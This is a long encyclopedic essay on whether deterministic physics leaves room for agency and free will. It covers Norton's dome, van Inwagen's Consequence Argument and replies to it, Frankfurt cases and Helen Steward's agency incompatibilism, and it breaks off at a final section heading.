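# Determinism and Agency: Whether Deterministic Physics Leaves Room for Agents, and Whether Agents Need It

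## What determinism, agency and free will mean

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Agency is the capacity to act, which involves at least the ability to pursue goals based on representations of the world. Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic world could contain agents. Some hold that it could not, because a person whose every movement follows from the distant past never really does anything. Others see no conflict. A smaller group holds that agency needs determinism, because an act that nothing settled in advance would merely happen to the person and not be hers.

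Mickelson, Campbell and White (2023), in *Introduction, Wiley Companion to Free Will*, trace determinism to the Stoics, who explained fate by natural causes and effects, and say the word entered this debate in the nineteenth century. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea its best-known image, an intelligence that could calculate the whole future and past if it knew every force and position at one instant. In 1884, William James described the determinist's future as one with "no ambiguous possibilities hidden in its womb". Most of the argument since then has been about free will, which requires more than agency does, and it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other without noticing.

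### Determinism

The exact definition compares possible worlds, that is, complete ways in which everything could go. Take all the worlds that obey a given set of laws, and write $s_w(t)$ for the complete state of world $w$ at time $t$. The laws are deterministic if any two of these worlds that agree completely at one time agree at all later times:

$$s_w(t_0) = s_v(t_0) \;\Rightarrow\; s_w(t) = s_v(t) \text{ for all } t > t_0.$$

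A world is deterministic if its laws are. A complete description of the world's state at a given time has to cover all of space. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer imagines a woman who stays outside a little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would stay, because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system.

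Determinism is different from predictability, although Laplace's image encourages people to equate them. Determinism concerns what the state and the laws fix, whether or not anyone could work it out. On an ideal, frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, Newton's laws fix the ball's path exactly, but each bounce off the obstacle's curved surface magnifies any difference in the starting direction. A player who knows that direction only to finite accuracy soon cannot predict where the ball will be.

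Determinism differs from the principle that every event has a cause. In Hoefer's example, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game has started on television. The start of the game caused the trip but did not guarantee it, since a phone call with bad news would have kept him in his chair. Every event could have causes of this kind even in a world that was not deterministic. One state can also determine another without causing it. In most deterministic theories, today's state fixes yesterday's as firmly as tomorrow's, but few people would say that today caused yesterday. The difference between causing and determining matters for agency. Ted's thirst and his fondness for the game look like his reasons for getting up. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail the same trip, but that state does not look like anyone's reason.

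Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. If a patient is fated to recover, she will recover whether or not she calls a doctor. In a deterministic world, by contrast, a patient may well recover only because she calls one. The laws and the past then determine her recovery by determining that she calls, and she would have died if she had not called.

### Where physics stands

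Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, deny that there are any universal, exceptionless laws of nature, and if they are right, determinism is false. For those who believe in such laws, whether determinism is true is a question for physics, and the answer is less clear than people often assume.

Classical mechanics is deterministic in most cases but not in all. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, discusses what he considers the simplest exception so far. A point of unit mass sits at rest on top of a frictionless dome. At distance $r$ from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by $h = \frac{2}{3g}\,r^{3/2}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape the pull of gravity along the slope works out at exactly $\sqrt{r}$, so Newton's second law becomes

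$$\frac{d^2 r}{dt^2} = \sqrt{r}.$$

One solution is $r = 0$ for all time, where the mass never moves. In other solutions, the mass rests until some time $T$ and then follows $r = \frac{1}{144}(t-T)^4$. Differentiating this twice gives $\frac{1}{12}(t-T)^2$, which is the square root of $r$, so the equation is satisfied. $T$ can be any moment, and the mass can slide off in any direction. At $T$ the force and the acceleration are both zero, so the motion is also consistent with Newton's first law. Two Newtonian worlds can therefore be identical up to noon and differ afterwards.

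The square root allows more than one solution. A standard theorem guarantees a single solution when the force does not change too sharply from place to place (the Lipschitz condition), but $\sqrt{r}$ has an infinite slope at $r = 0$, so the theorem does not apply. Norton acknowledges that he started from a textbook violation of the condition and worked back to a surface. Critics call the dome unphysical because any give in the material would spoil the shape at the top, and because quantum mechanics forbids placing a mass exactly at a point and exactly at rest. Norton agrees that no such dome can exist, but replies that an artificial case can still show what Newton's laws entail. Other philosophers still doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system.

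However that dispute is resolved, the dome illustrates the difference between indeterminism and objective chance, which are often conflated in the debate about agency. Indeterminism means only that the past and the laws do not fix the future. Objective chance is a probability that belongs to the world itself and would remain if nothing were unknown. On the dome, Newton's laws do not determine when the object starts to move, and they assign no probabilities to the possible moments. An argument that undetermined acts would be chance events therefore has to give a further reason to think that objective chances are involved.

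Quantum mechanics is deterministic on some interpretations and indeterministic on others. Even if it is indeterministic, that would not settle much about agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* describes a fallback called "near determinism", in which particles behave indeterministically but large objects, including human bodies, obey deterministic laws. Determinism as defined above would then be false, but anyone worried about its effect on human action would have just as much reason to worry.

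### Agency, free will and moral responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) contrasts choosing to pick up a cup of coffee with the beating of one's heart. Agency in the minimal sense is whatever makes the choice something a person does, rather than something that happens inside her. It requires little. A spider that feels a thread shake, runs to the spot and wraps the fly is pursuing a goal, guided by some internal record of where its prey is. Whether that record counts as a representation is open to dispute, but if it does, the spider is an agent.

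Free will is the control over one's choices that is commonly thought necessary for moral responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame for what one does. A sleepwalker who goes downstairs, steers round the furniture and unlocks the front door shows a good deal of agency. But if a burglar then walks in, few people would blame the sleepwalker, because he lacked the control that blame requires. By ordinary standards, an adult who reads a contract, thinks it over and signs it has both agency and free will, and she is responsible for keeping to the terms.

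Suppose a philosopher proves that the signer deserves blame for signing only if she could have refused, given exactly the same past and the same laws of nature. In a deterministic world she could not have refused, so she would not deserve blame. This would not weaken the case for calling the spider an agent, which did not rely on the spider being able to ignore the fly. Likewise, proving that spiders are agents in a deterministic world would not help a court decide whether the signer is to blame.

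Free will requires agency, since a thing that cannot act has no choices to control. Anything that rules out agency therefore rules out free will too. But agency may not require free will, so a proof that determinism excludes free will would not settle whether it also excludes agency.

Both links are disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think agency requires free will, which would mean that the spider either has free will or is not an agent. It also describes John Martin Fischer's view that determinism would remove the control that free will needs but not the weaker kind that responsibility needs. These disputes arise partly because "free will" has no agreed meaning. The older account defines it as the ability to do otherwise, while a newer family of accounts defines it as being the source of one's own acts. Mickelson and colleagues observe that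 philosophers often reject working definitions that others offer as neutral, on the grounds that they beg the question.

### Three claims and the positions they generate

Three claims about agency and determinism are at issue:

- **(A)** Agency is compatible with determinism: at least one possible deterministic world contains agents.
- **(B)** Agency requires determinism: every possible world that contains agents is deterministic.
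- **(C)** Agency requires indeterminism: no possible world that contains agents is deterministic.

C is the denial of A, so exactly one of the two is true. B can be true or false in either case. That leaves four consistent combinations, each corresponding to a different answer about where agents could exist.

| A | B | C | Agents can exist in | The same pattern for free will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
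| true | false | false | deterministic and indeterministic worlds | compatibilists who think free will can do without determinism |
| true | true | false | deterministic worlds only | compatibilists who think free will needs determinism |
| false | false | true | indeterministic worlds only | libertarians, hard determinists |
| false | true | true | no world | sceptics who think free will impossible for anyone |

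The bottom row holds because, if B and C are both true, an agent's world must be both deterministic (by B) and not deterministic (by C), so no possible world contains an agent. Anyone who thinks agency is possible must therefore reject B or C, and if she keeps B, she must also accept A.

The contradiction depends on B and C being about the same thing. Someone might require only that a decision, once made, reliably produce the movement, and require indeterminism only earlier, while the agent is weighing her options. Those requirements are weaker than B and C, and a single indeterministic world can meet both. Much of the literature on chance and control consists of attempts to find a place for indeterminism where it does not undermine the agent's control.

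The established names are for views about free will, so they fit the three claims only when "free will" replaces "agency". Compatibilism is then claim A. David Hume went further and argued that freedom needs determinism, or at least, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, a principle of the form "same cause, same effect". If he meant full determinism, he belongs in the second row. Incompatibilism is claim C. Libertarians are incompatibilists who hold that we have free will and infer that determinism is false. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who hold that determinism is true and infer that we have no free will. The two camps share a row because they agree about what is possible and disagree only about what our world is like.

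Free-will sceptics hold that we lack the free will required for deserved praise and blame, whether or not determinism is true, but they do not all belong in the same row of the grid. Derk Pereboom argues that ordinary human beings would lack free will whether events were deterministic or indeterministic. As Mickelson and colleagues point out, he does not claim that free will is impossible for every conceivable being, so his view belongs in the bottom row for creatures like us but not for agents in general. Galen Strawson does hold that free will is impossible for anyone. Mickelson and colleagues group him with philosophers who find the obstacle in facts about the person herself, such as her mental make-up when she acts, rather than in the remote past or the laws. On his view, Claim C about free will is trivially true, because free will does not exist in any world, and determinism has nothing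 to do with it. The grid does not record these reasons, only where each party thinks free will is possible.

A philosopher can consistently hold that determinism allows agency but rules out free will. On this view, spiders, sleepwalkers and even adults signing contracts could act in a deterministic world, but none of them would have free will. The reverse view, that determinism allows free will but rules out agency, is inconsistent because free will requires agency.

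Compatibilism is the majority view of free will among academic philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 59.2% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% no free will (PhilPeople, *Free will*). Another 4.6% were undecided, and 2.5% found the question too unclear to answer. In the part of the sample comparable with the 2009 survey, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8%, while support for libertarianism and for no free will each fell by a percentage point or two.

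The question was about free will, not agency. Since free will requires agency, the 59% who favour compatibilism should, if they are consistent, also favour claim A about agency. Libertarians and those who deny free will could either accept or reject claim A. The figures don't show how popular claim B is, because philosophers who think freedom needs determinism and those who think it doesn't would both have chosen "compatibilism".

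## The argument that determinism leaves no choice, and the replies

The Consequence Argument is the best-known argument that determinism rules out free will. No one has any say over the laws of nature or over what the world was like before there were people. If determinism is true, everything a person does today follows from the laws and that distant past together. It seems to follow that no one has any say over what she does today either. Carl Ginet published an argument of this kind in 1966. Peter van Inwagen published his own in 1975, and much of the later discussion concerns a formal version in his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*.

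Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, gives a simpler argument for the same conclusion. He compares a person making a decision to a traveller at a fork in the road. Jane, who is deciding whether to confess or keep up a deception, has free will on this occasion if she can take either fork. In a deterministic world the road has no forks, so she apparently can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* objects that the comparison assumes what it should prove. Without the metaphor, the argument is just the claim that a person can do only what is consistent with the actual past and the actual laws, which compatibilists deny. The Consequence Argument is more ambitious because it is meant to start from premises that compatibilists also accept.

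### The derivation

Van Inwagen writes $\mathbf{N}p$ for "$p$, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether $p$". He writes $\Box p$ for "it is logically necessary that $p$" and $p \rightarrow q$ for "if $p$ then $q$". He then proposes two rules of inference.

- **Alpha:** from $\Box p$, infer $\mathbf{N}p$.
- **Beta:** from $\mathbf{N}p$ and $\mathbf{N}(p \rightarrow q)$, infer $\mathbf{N}q$.

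Alpha is the rule that no one has a choice about a logical truth, such as that it will either rain tomorrow or not. Beta is the rule that if no one has a choice about a fact, no one has a choice about its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Beta with a poker game. Diamond Jim holds two pairs, and he has no power over the fact that Calamity Sam has drawn a straight flush or the fact that a straight flush beats two pairs. So he has no power over the fact that Sam's hand beats his.

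Let $H$ describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any agents, let $L$ be the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and let $P$ be any truth at all, for instance that Ted went to the fridge during the game. The derivation takes seven lines:

1. $\Box((H \wedge L) \rightarrow P)$, by determinism
2. $\Box(H \rightarrow (L \rightarrow P))$, from 1 by elementary logic
3. $\mathbf{N}(H \rightarrow (L \rightarrow P))$, from 2 by Alpha
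4. $\mathbf{N}H$, a premise: the past is fixed
5. $\mathbf{N}(L \rightarrow P)$, from 3 and 4 by Beta
6. $\mathbf{N}L$, a premise: the laws are fixed
7. $\mathbf{N}P$, from 5 and 6 by Beta

According to line 7, Ted went to the fridge and no one, including Ted, ever had a choice about it. Since $P$ could be any truth, the same conclusion follows for everything anyone has ever done.

The Consequence Argument depends on Beta. It would be a fallacy to infer that $P$ is necessary just because $H$ and $L$ are true and necessarily lead to $P$. For example, it is necessary that if it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow, but it does not follow that tomorrow's rain is necessary. The Consequence Argument avoids this mistake by starting from the stronger claim that no one has a choice about $H$ or $L$, and using Beta to infer that no one has a choice about $P$.

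### A coin that nobody tosses

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta is invalid. They first proved that anyone who accepts Alpha and Beta must also accept agglomeration: if no one has a choice about $p$, and no one has a choice about $q$, then no one has a choice about $p$ and $q$ together. Hausmann (2025) sets out the proof in *How to Make Beta Better*. It starts from the logical truth $p \rightarrow (q \rightarrow (p \wedge q))$, which no one has a choice about, by Alpha. Given $\mathbf{N}p$, Beta yields $\mathbf{N}(q \rightarrow (p \wedge q))$, and given $\mathbf{N}q$ as well, a second use of Beta yields $\mathbf{N}(p \wedge q)$.

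Suppose Sally has a fair coin in her pocket that she could toss but doesn't. Let $p$ be "the coin does not fall heads" and $q$ be "the coin does not fall tails". Both are true, because the coin never leaves her pocket. Sally has no choice about $p$, since she can't choose to make a fair coin fall heads, and for the same reason she has no choice about $q$. But she does have a choice about whether $p$ and $q$ are both true. If she had tossed the coin, it would have fallen heads or tails, and either $p$ or $q$ would have been false. So $\mathbf{N}p$ and $\mathbf{N}q$ are true while $\mathbf{N}(p \wedge q)$ is false. Agglomeration therefore fails, and since hardly anyone doubts Alpha, Beta fails too.

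Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition of $\mathbf{N}$. In the version Hausmann discusses, a proposition is *untouchable* if it is true and no human being has ever been able to do anything such that, had she done it, the proposition might have been false. The coin case is then no longer a counterexample. Sally was able to toss the coin, and if she had, it might have fallen heads, so "the coin does not fall heads" is not untouchable.

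Van Inwagen is less confident in the new rule than he once was in the old one. Hausmann thinks he should be more confident, because the rule follows from standard principles for reasoning about what would have happened. Suppose $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" are both untouchable. Then both would still be true if anyone did anything she is able to do. So $q$ would be true as well, which means $q$ is also untouchable.

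Other philosophers kept the old meaning of $\mathbf{N}$ and changed the rule. David Widerker proposed in 1987 that lack of choice should pass from $p$ to $q$ only when $p$ logically entails $q$. Sally's coin is not a counterexample to this rule, because neither "not heads" nor "not tails" entails the two together. The argument then needs only three lines: no one has a choice about $H \wedge L$, $H \wedge L$ entails $P$, and so no one has a choice about $P$.

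So the Consequence Argument can be made valid, but van Inwagen's definition makes its premises stronger than before. Few people would claim to have a choice about the distant past, but it is much less obvious that no one is able to do anything such that, if she did it, the distant past might have been different. Hausmann leaves open whether the premises are true on the new reading, and several of the replies below involve denying that they are.

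Beta also creates problems for incompatibilists. According to Fischer and Ravizza, in *When the Will is Free*, van Inwagen holds that anyone who accepts Beta should concede that we are seldom free to do otherwise even if determinism is false, and some philosophers have used a version of the rule to argue that undetermined choices are not up to us either.

### What "could have done otherwise" means

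The oldest compatibilist reply concerns the meaning of "could". David Hume proposed it in the eighteenth century, and G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer took it up in the twentieth. Suppose a professor keeps her hand down during a vote. On their view, to say that she could have raised it means that she would have raised it if she had chosen to. This can be true even if the past and the laws determined that she would choose to keep it down. This reading also distinguishes her from a colleague whose arm is strapped to his chair, who would not have raised it whatever he chose.

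If this conditional analysis is right, the original Beta fails even without the coin examples. The professor has no choice about the distant past or the laws, because she would not change them however hard she tried. She does have a choice about her hand, because if she had tried to raise it, it would have gone up. So the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Incompatibilists replied that Beta was more plausible than any such account of "could".

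The simple form of the analysis has its own problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with the case of Danielle. She is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings her a blond Labrador puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes, and she happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond one, she would have done so, so the simple analysis implies that she could have. But she couldn't have, because she was unable to want to. J. L. Austin, Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer all criticised conditional analyses, and many compatibilists gave up the simple form. Adding "and she could have wanted to" doesn't help, because that "could" also needs an analysis.

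Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Michael Smith have since defended a more careful variant of the analysis, often called the new dispositionalism. They treat an ability as something like the fragility of a glass, which the glass has even if nobody ever drops it. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* gives a definition along these lines. A violinist is able to play if she has skills and other inner properties that would lead her to play if she had an instrument and decided to. Danielle lacks the inner basis for picking up blond dogs, so this account correctly implies that she is unable to pick one up. A violinist who has decided to spend the evening reading still has her skills, whether or not determinism is true.

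Incompatibilists can grant all of this and still object. A violinist stranded on an island without an instrument has kept her skill, but in a clear sense she can't play tonight. Incompatibilists think that in a deterministic world, everyone is in roughly that position with respect to everything they don't do. Dispositionalists have to explain why a missing violin takes away the opportunity to play but a past that determines she will spend the evening reading does not. They can say that without a violin she would fail to play even if she decided to, whereas a determining past works through her decision. I think that is a real difference, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that decision was the only one open to her.

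A different reply treats the dispute as partly verbal. Whether someone "can" do a thing often depends on which facts the speaker has in mind. An Estonian who has never studied Finnish can speak it in the sense that she could easily learn, but not in the sense that she could work as an interpreter now. Perhaps compatibilists have in mind only facts about the agent and her surroundings, while incompatibilists include the whole past and all the laws of nature, so both are right. Van Inwagen rejects this. He says both sides mean by "can" what ordinary people mean when they are deciding what to do and believe each option is open to them, so one side must be wrong.

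Michael Slote raised a different objection to Beta in 1982. He argued that when we call a fact unavoidable for someone, we mean that it came about without involving her agency at all, as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon did for everyone now alive. The distant past and the laws are unavoidable in this sense, but the professor's vote is not, because it came about through her own deliberation, even if the past determined how that deliberation would go. Slote concluded that unavoidability does not always pass from facts to their consequences. This is plausible for the everyday notion, but it does not affect van Inwagen's later definition, because untouchability does pass to consequences, so a compatibilist has to deny a premise of the repaired argument.

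### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis replied in 1981 to the following argument. Suppose that a professor in a deterministic world kept her hand down but was able to raise it. The past and the laws of nature together entail that she kept it down, so if she had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. Incompatibilists think this would give her an absurd power to change the past or the laws, so they conclude that she was not able to raise her hand.

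Lewis replied that this argument confuses two abilities. The first is the ability to do something that itself violates a law or causes a violation. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have this ability. The second is the ability to do something such that, if one did it, some actual law would have been broken. Lewis held that the professor has only the second ability.

His reason comes from his theory of what would have happened if things had gone differently. To work out what would have followed if the professor had raised her hand, we consider a world whose past is exactly like ours until shortly before her decision. Then a small event occurs that our laws rule out, which Lewis called a miracle, and everything afterward follows our laws. The miracle leads her to decide differently, and so she raises her hand. She does not cause the miracle, because it happens before she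 decides. It also violates only our laws, since the laws of the world in which it happens are slightly different and permit it.

Other compatibilists, beginning with John Saunders in 1968, keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. On this view, if the professor had raised her hand, history would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a comparison to explain why this need not give her power over the past. Someone might truly say that if she were dancing on the French Riviera right now, she would be a lot richer than she is. She would have needed the money beforehand to get there; dancing would not make her rich. In the same way, the professor would not have altered the past by raising her hand, although she would have raised it only if the past had been different.

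The distinction gives compatibilists an answer whichever way $\mathbf{N}$ is defined. *Freedom and Miracles* presents a version of the argument in which $\mathbf{N}p$ means that no one ever had the power to cause $p$ to be false. The premises about the past and the laws are then hard to deny, but a follower of Lewis can reject Beta. On this view, the professor was able to cause her hand to go up even though the past and the laws rule it out, but raising it would not have caused the past or the laws to be different. If $\mathbf{N}$ means untouchability, Beta is valid, but the follower of Lewis can reject the premise that the laws are untouchable.

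*Thinking about Free Will*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that van Inwagen has called Lewis's paper "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism". He nevertheless finds even the second ability incredible. He defines a miracle as an event inconsistent with the whole truth about the past and the laws. In a deterministic world where the professor keeps her hand down, raising it would be a miracle in this sense, so saying that she was able to raise it implies that she was able to perform a miracle.

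The review defends Lewis, and so does *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, which says his view sounds incredible because of the phrase "a law is broken". Lewis needs only the claim that the laws of the actual world differ from those of the world where her hand goes up. Van Inwagen's definition also makes miracles much less impressive than they sound. In a deterministic world, every act that someone leaves undone would have been a miracle, even scratching an ear. Anyone who already thinks that people could have done such things will not be alarmed to hear that they could have performed miracles in this sense.

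*Ginet's Principle* (van Inwagen, 2025) has a different target. The principle is that our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past. Van Inwagen takes it to imply that any world that might have been actual, had someone done something she was able to do, shares some momentary states with ours. This is a problem for compatibilists who hold that, if we had acted differently, the past would have been different all the way back. Lewis can accept the implication, since the worlds he considers match ours exactly until shortly before the decision. Van Inwagen still needs the premise that the laws are fixed to argue against Lewis.

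Neither side has a decisive argument. It is natural to think that the past and the laws of nature limit what we can do, but the two sides disagree about how. On one reading, we merely lack the power to affect them. On the other, we can do only what would not require them to be different, in which case determinism leaves us no alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia grants that the second reading is natural and simple, but that reading leads almost directly to incompatibilism, so a compatibilist has no reason to accept it at the outset. The argument therefore fails to show that compatibilists contradict something they already believe. It does show that, to hold that determinism leaves us alternatives, they must accept that we can do things that would require the past or the laws to be different.

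### Laws that only summarise

Lewis's reply leaves open what laws are. On the Humean view, named after David Hume and shared by Lewis, laws summarize what happens throughout the world's history, including the future, but do not make anything happen. If that is right, the laws depend partly on what people do. Had the professor raised her hand, the pattern of events would have been different, and its best summary might have been different too. The premise that no one has any choice about the laws then looks much weaker than it does if laws govern events.

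Helen Beebee and Alfred Mele examined this reply in 2002. According to *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, they argued that the Humean view supports even the ability that Lewis rejected, the ability to break a law. This result is awkward because a Humean has to explain why people can raise their hands but can't throw stones faster than light, without saying that the laws prevent such throws.

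Beebee returned to the problem in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, where she defends Lewis against the charge that acting freely in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that, given his view of laws, he can't rule out that we have that ability, and she counts this against his position. Her solution is a broadly conditional account of abilities. Presumably the professor lacks the ability to throw a stone faster than light because she would fail however hard she tried, whereas she would succeed if she tried to raise her hand. The Humean reply therefore needs some version of the conditional analysis, and incompatibilists tend to reject such analyses.

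Barry Loewer bases his version of the Humean reply on statistical mechanics, which uses probabilities over arrangements of particles to explain how heat and gases behave. It distinguishes a system's micro-state, which is its complete physical state, from its macro-state, which is a coarser description (such as a gas's temperature and pressure) that many micro-states satisfy. Loewer's summary of the world contains the laws of motion, the claim that the universe began in a particular, highly ordered macro-state, and a probability distribution over the micro-states compatible with that macro-state.

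To work out what would have happened if the professor had raised her hand, Loewer keeps the macro-state around her as it was when she decided and considers micro-states that lead to the other decision. If the laws are deterministic in both directions of time, a different micro-state at that moment requires a different one at every earlier moment, so the distant past would have differed in microscopic detail, although its macro-state would have been much the same. The premise that the past is fixed is then false if it refers to the complete state of the world. The professor couldn't use this to bring about a past she wanted, because she can't know which microscopic differences go with which decision. But anyone who accepts the reply must accept that the microscopic detail of the distant past depends, in this sense, on what people decide now.

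### Responsibility without alternatives

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt proposed a way for compatibilists to avoid the dispute. Many people on both sides had assumed that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt tried to show that this principle is false, however one understands "could".

Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, but would rather not intervene. He has secretly arranged to detect any sign that Jones is wavering and, if there is one, to manipulate him into shooting. Jones never wavers. He shoots Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones seems as responsible as he would have been without Black, yet because of Black he could not have avoided shooting Smith. If so, responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise, and people could be responsible for what they do even if the Consequence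 Argument is sound.

The best-known response is that Black leaves Jones with a "flicker of freedom". Black needs a sign to act on, so Jones could have given one, and then he would not have shot Smith on his own. John Martin Fischer replies that an alternative this slight can't explain why Jones is responsible. Defenders of the flicker insist that it matters morally whether Jones shoots on his own or because Black makes him. Others have devised more elaborate stories meant to leave Jones no relevant alternative, and the debate continues.

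Vihvelin objects that Jones keeps his ability to do otherwise in Frankfurt's case. Black could remove it but doesn't, and someone who could lose an ability at any moment still has it. Dispositionalists agree, because they judge abilities by what an agent would do if nothing interfered. This test may be too generous. Fischer would say that they have described the control Jones has in doing what he actually does, which is less than the control of someone who could also have refrained.

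Van Inwagen also still links responsibility to alternatives. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (van Inwagen 2025) defends the weaker principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she was able on some occasion to act otherwise than she did. The shooting of Smith is no counterexample, since Jones may have been able to act otherwise earlier in his life. But if the Consequence Argument is sound, no one in a deterministic world has ever been able to act otherwise.

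Frankfurt's approach also gives up defending the ability to do otherwise, which people care about for reasons besides praise and blame. When choosing a career, for instance, they want the choice to be a real one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most compatibilists now concentrate on responsibility, and philosophers often use "compatibilism" for the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Some of the 59% of respondents who supported compatibilism in the PhilPapers survey may therefore think that the Consequence Argument succeeds but that people can still be responsible for what they do.

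### What each reply denies, and what happens to agency

| Reply | What its defenders deny |
|---|---|
| Simple conditional analysis (Moore, Ayer) | Beta, as van Inwagen first stated it |
| Selective unavoidability (Slote) | Beta |
| Local miracles (Lewis) | that the laws are fixed, in the sense of untouchable |
| Different past (Saunders) | that the past is fixed, in the sense of untouchable |
| Humean laws (Beebee and Mele) | that no one has a choice about the laws |
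| Statistical mechanics (Loewer) | that the past is fixed in its microscopic detail |
| Frankfurt cases (Frankfurt, Fischer) | no step of the argument, only that responsibility needs alternatives |

The table leaves out the new dispositionalists because their account of ability does not by itself show which step is wrong. It also leaves out Christian List's reply that the argument confuses the level of physics with the level of agents.

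Suppose all these replies fail and the argument is sound. It then shows that Ted went to the fridge and that no one ever had a choice about it. He lacked the freedom to do otherwise, so he lacked free will if free will requires that freedom. But nothing in the argument's seven lines implies that his thirst and his fondness for the game played no part in getting him there. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an incompatibilist can accept that people in a deterministic world deliberate, make choices in the way a dog or a young child does, and affect what happens by choosing.

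The conclusion that a deterministic world contains no agents, not even spiders, requires the further premise that something acts only if it could have refrained.

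## The view that agency needs an open future

Helen Steward defends a qualified version of that premise, which she calls agency incompatibilism. It amounts to claim C, that agency requires indeterminism. In *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, Steward (2009) starts from the claim that to act is to settle something, or to bring it about that one of several genuinely possible alternatives obtains. Someone who walks across a room settles how fast she goes and which side of the table she passes. To do this she needs, at the moment she acts, a two-way power, which is a power to do a thing or not to do it. Something with only a one-way power could cause an outcome, but it couldn't settle whether the outcome happened, because that would already be settled.

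The argument then takes four lines:

1. Whatever acts settles, at the time it acts, how some part of its own body moves or changes.
2. Nothing can settle a matter that is already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature settled every such matter before there were any animals.
4. So if determinism is true, nothing acts.

This conclusion is stronger than that of the Consequence Argument, which is that Ted would have no choice about going to the fridge in a deterministic world. If Steward is right, his body would travel there, but he wouldn't do anything. The same would hold for cats, birds and every other animal complex enough to count as an agent.

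### How much has to be open

In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) holds that when an agent acts, what she does must fit some description, perhaps a very detailed one, such that she was able not to do what it describes. She need not have been able to refrain from that general kind of action. Steward grants that a bored cat may be unable to resist stalking a mouse it has just spotted, but the cat can still take one route or another, creep faster or slower, and crouch here or there. Similarly, a mother whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stay outside, yet she can go in by the front door or the back.

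Steward treats decisions similarly. Joe has every reason to move in with his girlfriend and no reason against it. Many libertarians would say that his decision is free only if he could have decided against moving in at that moment, with exactly the same past. Steward thinks this would merely be the freedom to go mad, and she agrees with compatibilists that nobody should want it. Joe needs only the power not to decide just then. He might have thought for another minute, or put the matter off until he had talked to a friend. She also uses this smaller demand to answer the objection that an undetermined decision is a matter of luck.

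Even so, determinism rules out what she asks for, because the past and the laws of nature would fix the cat's exact route and the exact moment of Joe's decision.

### Why acting might be settling

Most philosophers of action hold some form of the causal theory, on which a person acts when her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her body to move in the right sort of way. Such states can cause movements in a deterministic world, so on this theory a deterministic world can contain actions. Steward therefore has to show that the causal theory is wrong, or at least that it isn't the obvious default.

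Steward first objects to the phrase "the right sort of way". Suppose a spy wants a mission to succeed and believes that it will fail unless he blinks at a certain moment. The thought makes him so nervous that his eyes twitch at the right time. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't act. No one has found an account of the right way that excludes all such cases without assuming what it should explain, and Steward suspects that what is missing is the agent being the source of the movement. She also points to pacing, fidgeting and absent-minded habits, which look like things people do although no particular belief or desire seems to cause them. And she thinks the theory relies on the idea of an agent from the start, because it refers to *bodily* movements and only agents have bodies in the relevant sense, unlike a clock, which has moving parts but no owner who moves them.

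Her positive case concerns how people ordinarily think. According to Steward, infants already distinguish things that move themselves from things moved by something else. Adults easily understand weakness of will, where someone has excellent reasons and a firm intention to get up but doesn't. She concludes that we think of reasons and intentions as never enough by themselves, because the agent also has to act. She says this way of thinking presumably evolved because it is useful, so we should presume that it is roughly true until someone shows otherwise.

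These arguments vary in strength. The twitching spy is a real problem for the causal theory, but it doesn't support the view that agency needs an open future, because the twitch wouldn't be an action even if it were undetermined. Weakness of will shows that intentions can fail to produce movements, but it doesn't show that when someone does get up, it was open whether she would, given everything about her and her surroundings.

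### An argument that is not about blame

Incompatibilists usually say that determinism threatens responsibility because it would be unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. Without appealing to fairness, Steward argues that determinism rules out responsibility because it rules out agents, and only agents can be responsible for anything.

This difference matters for Frankfurt's case, in which Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith. Fischer's objection to the flicker of freedom, which Pereboom shares, also applies to Steward's alternatives, because someone who injects heroin is to blame whichever arm they use. Steward accepts this but replies that her alternatives are meant to explain how an action can exist at all, a question that comes before blame. She adds that if Black had stepped in and controlled what happened, the shooting would have been Black's action and not Jones's.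 Jones could therefore have avoided *acting* as he did, even if he couldn't have prevented Smith from being shot.

Steward's account also avoids a suspicious feature of many libertarian views, which make human beings the only large objects in nature to escape determinism. She holds that the special feature of agents appeared in animals long before humans existed. Animals are not responsible for what they do because they lack moral understanding, not because they are machines.

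### Settling from inside a chain

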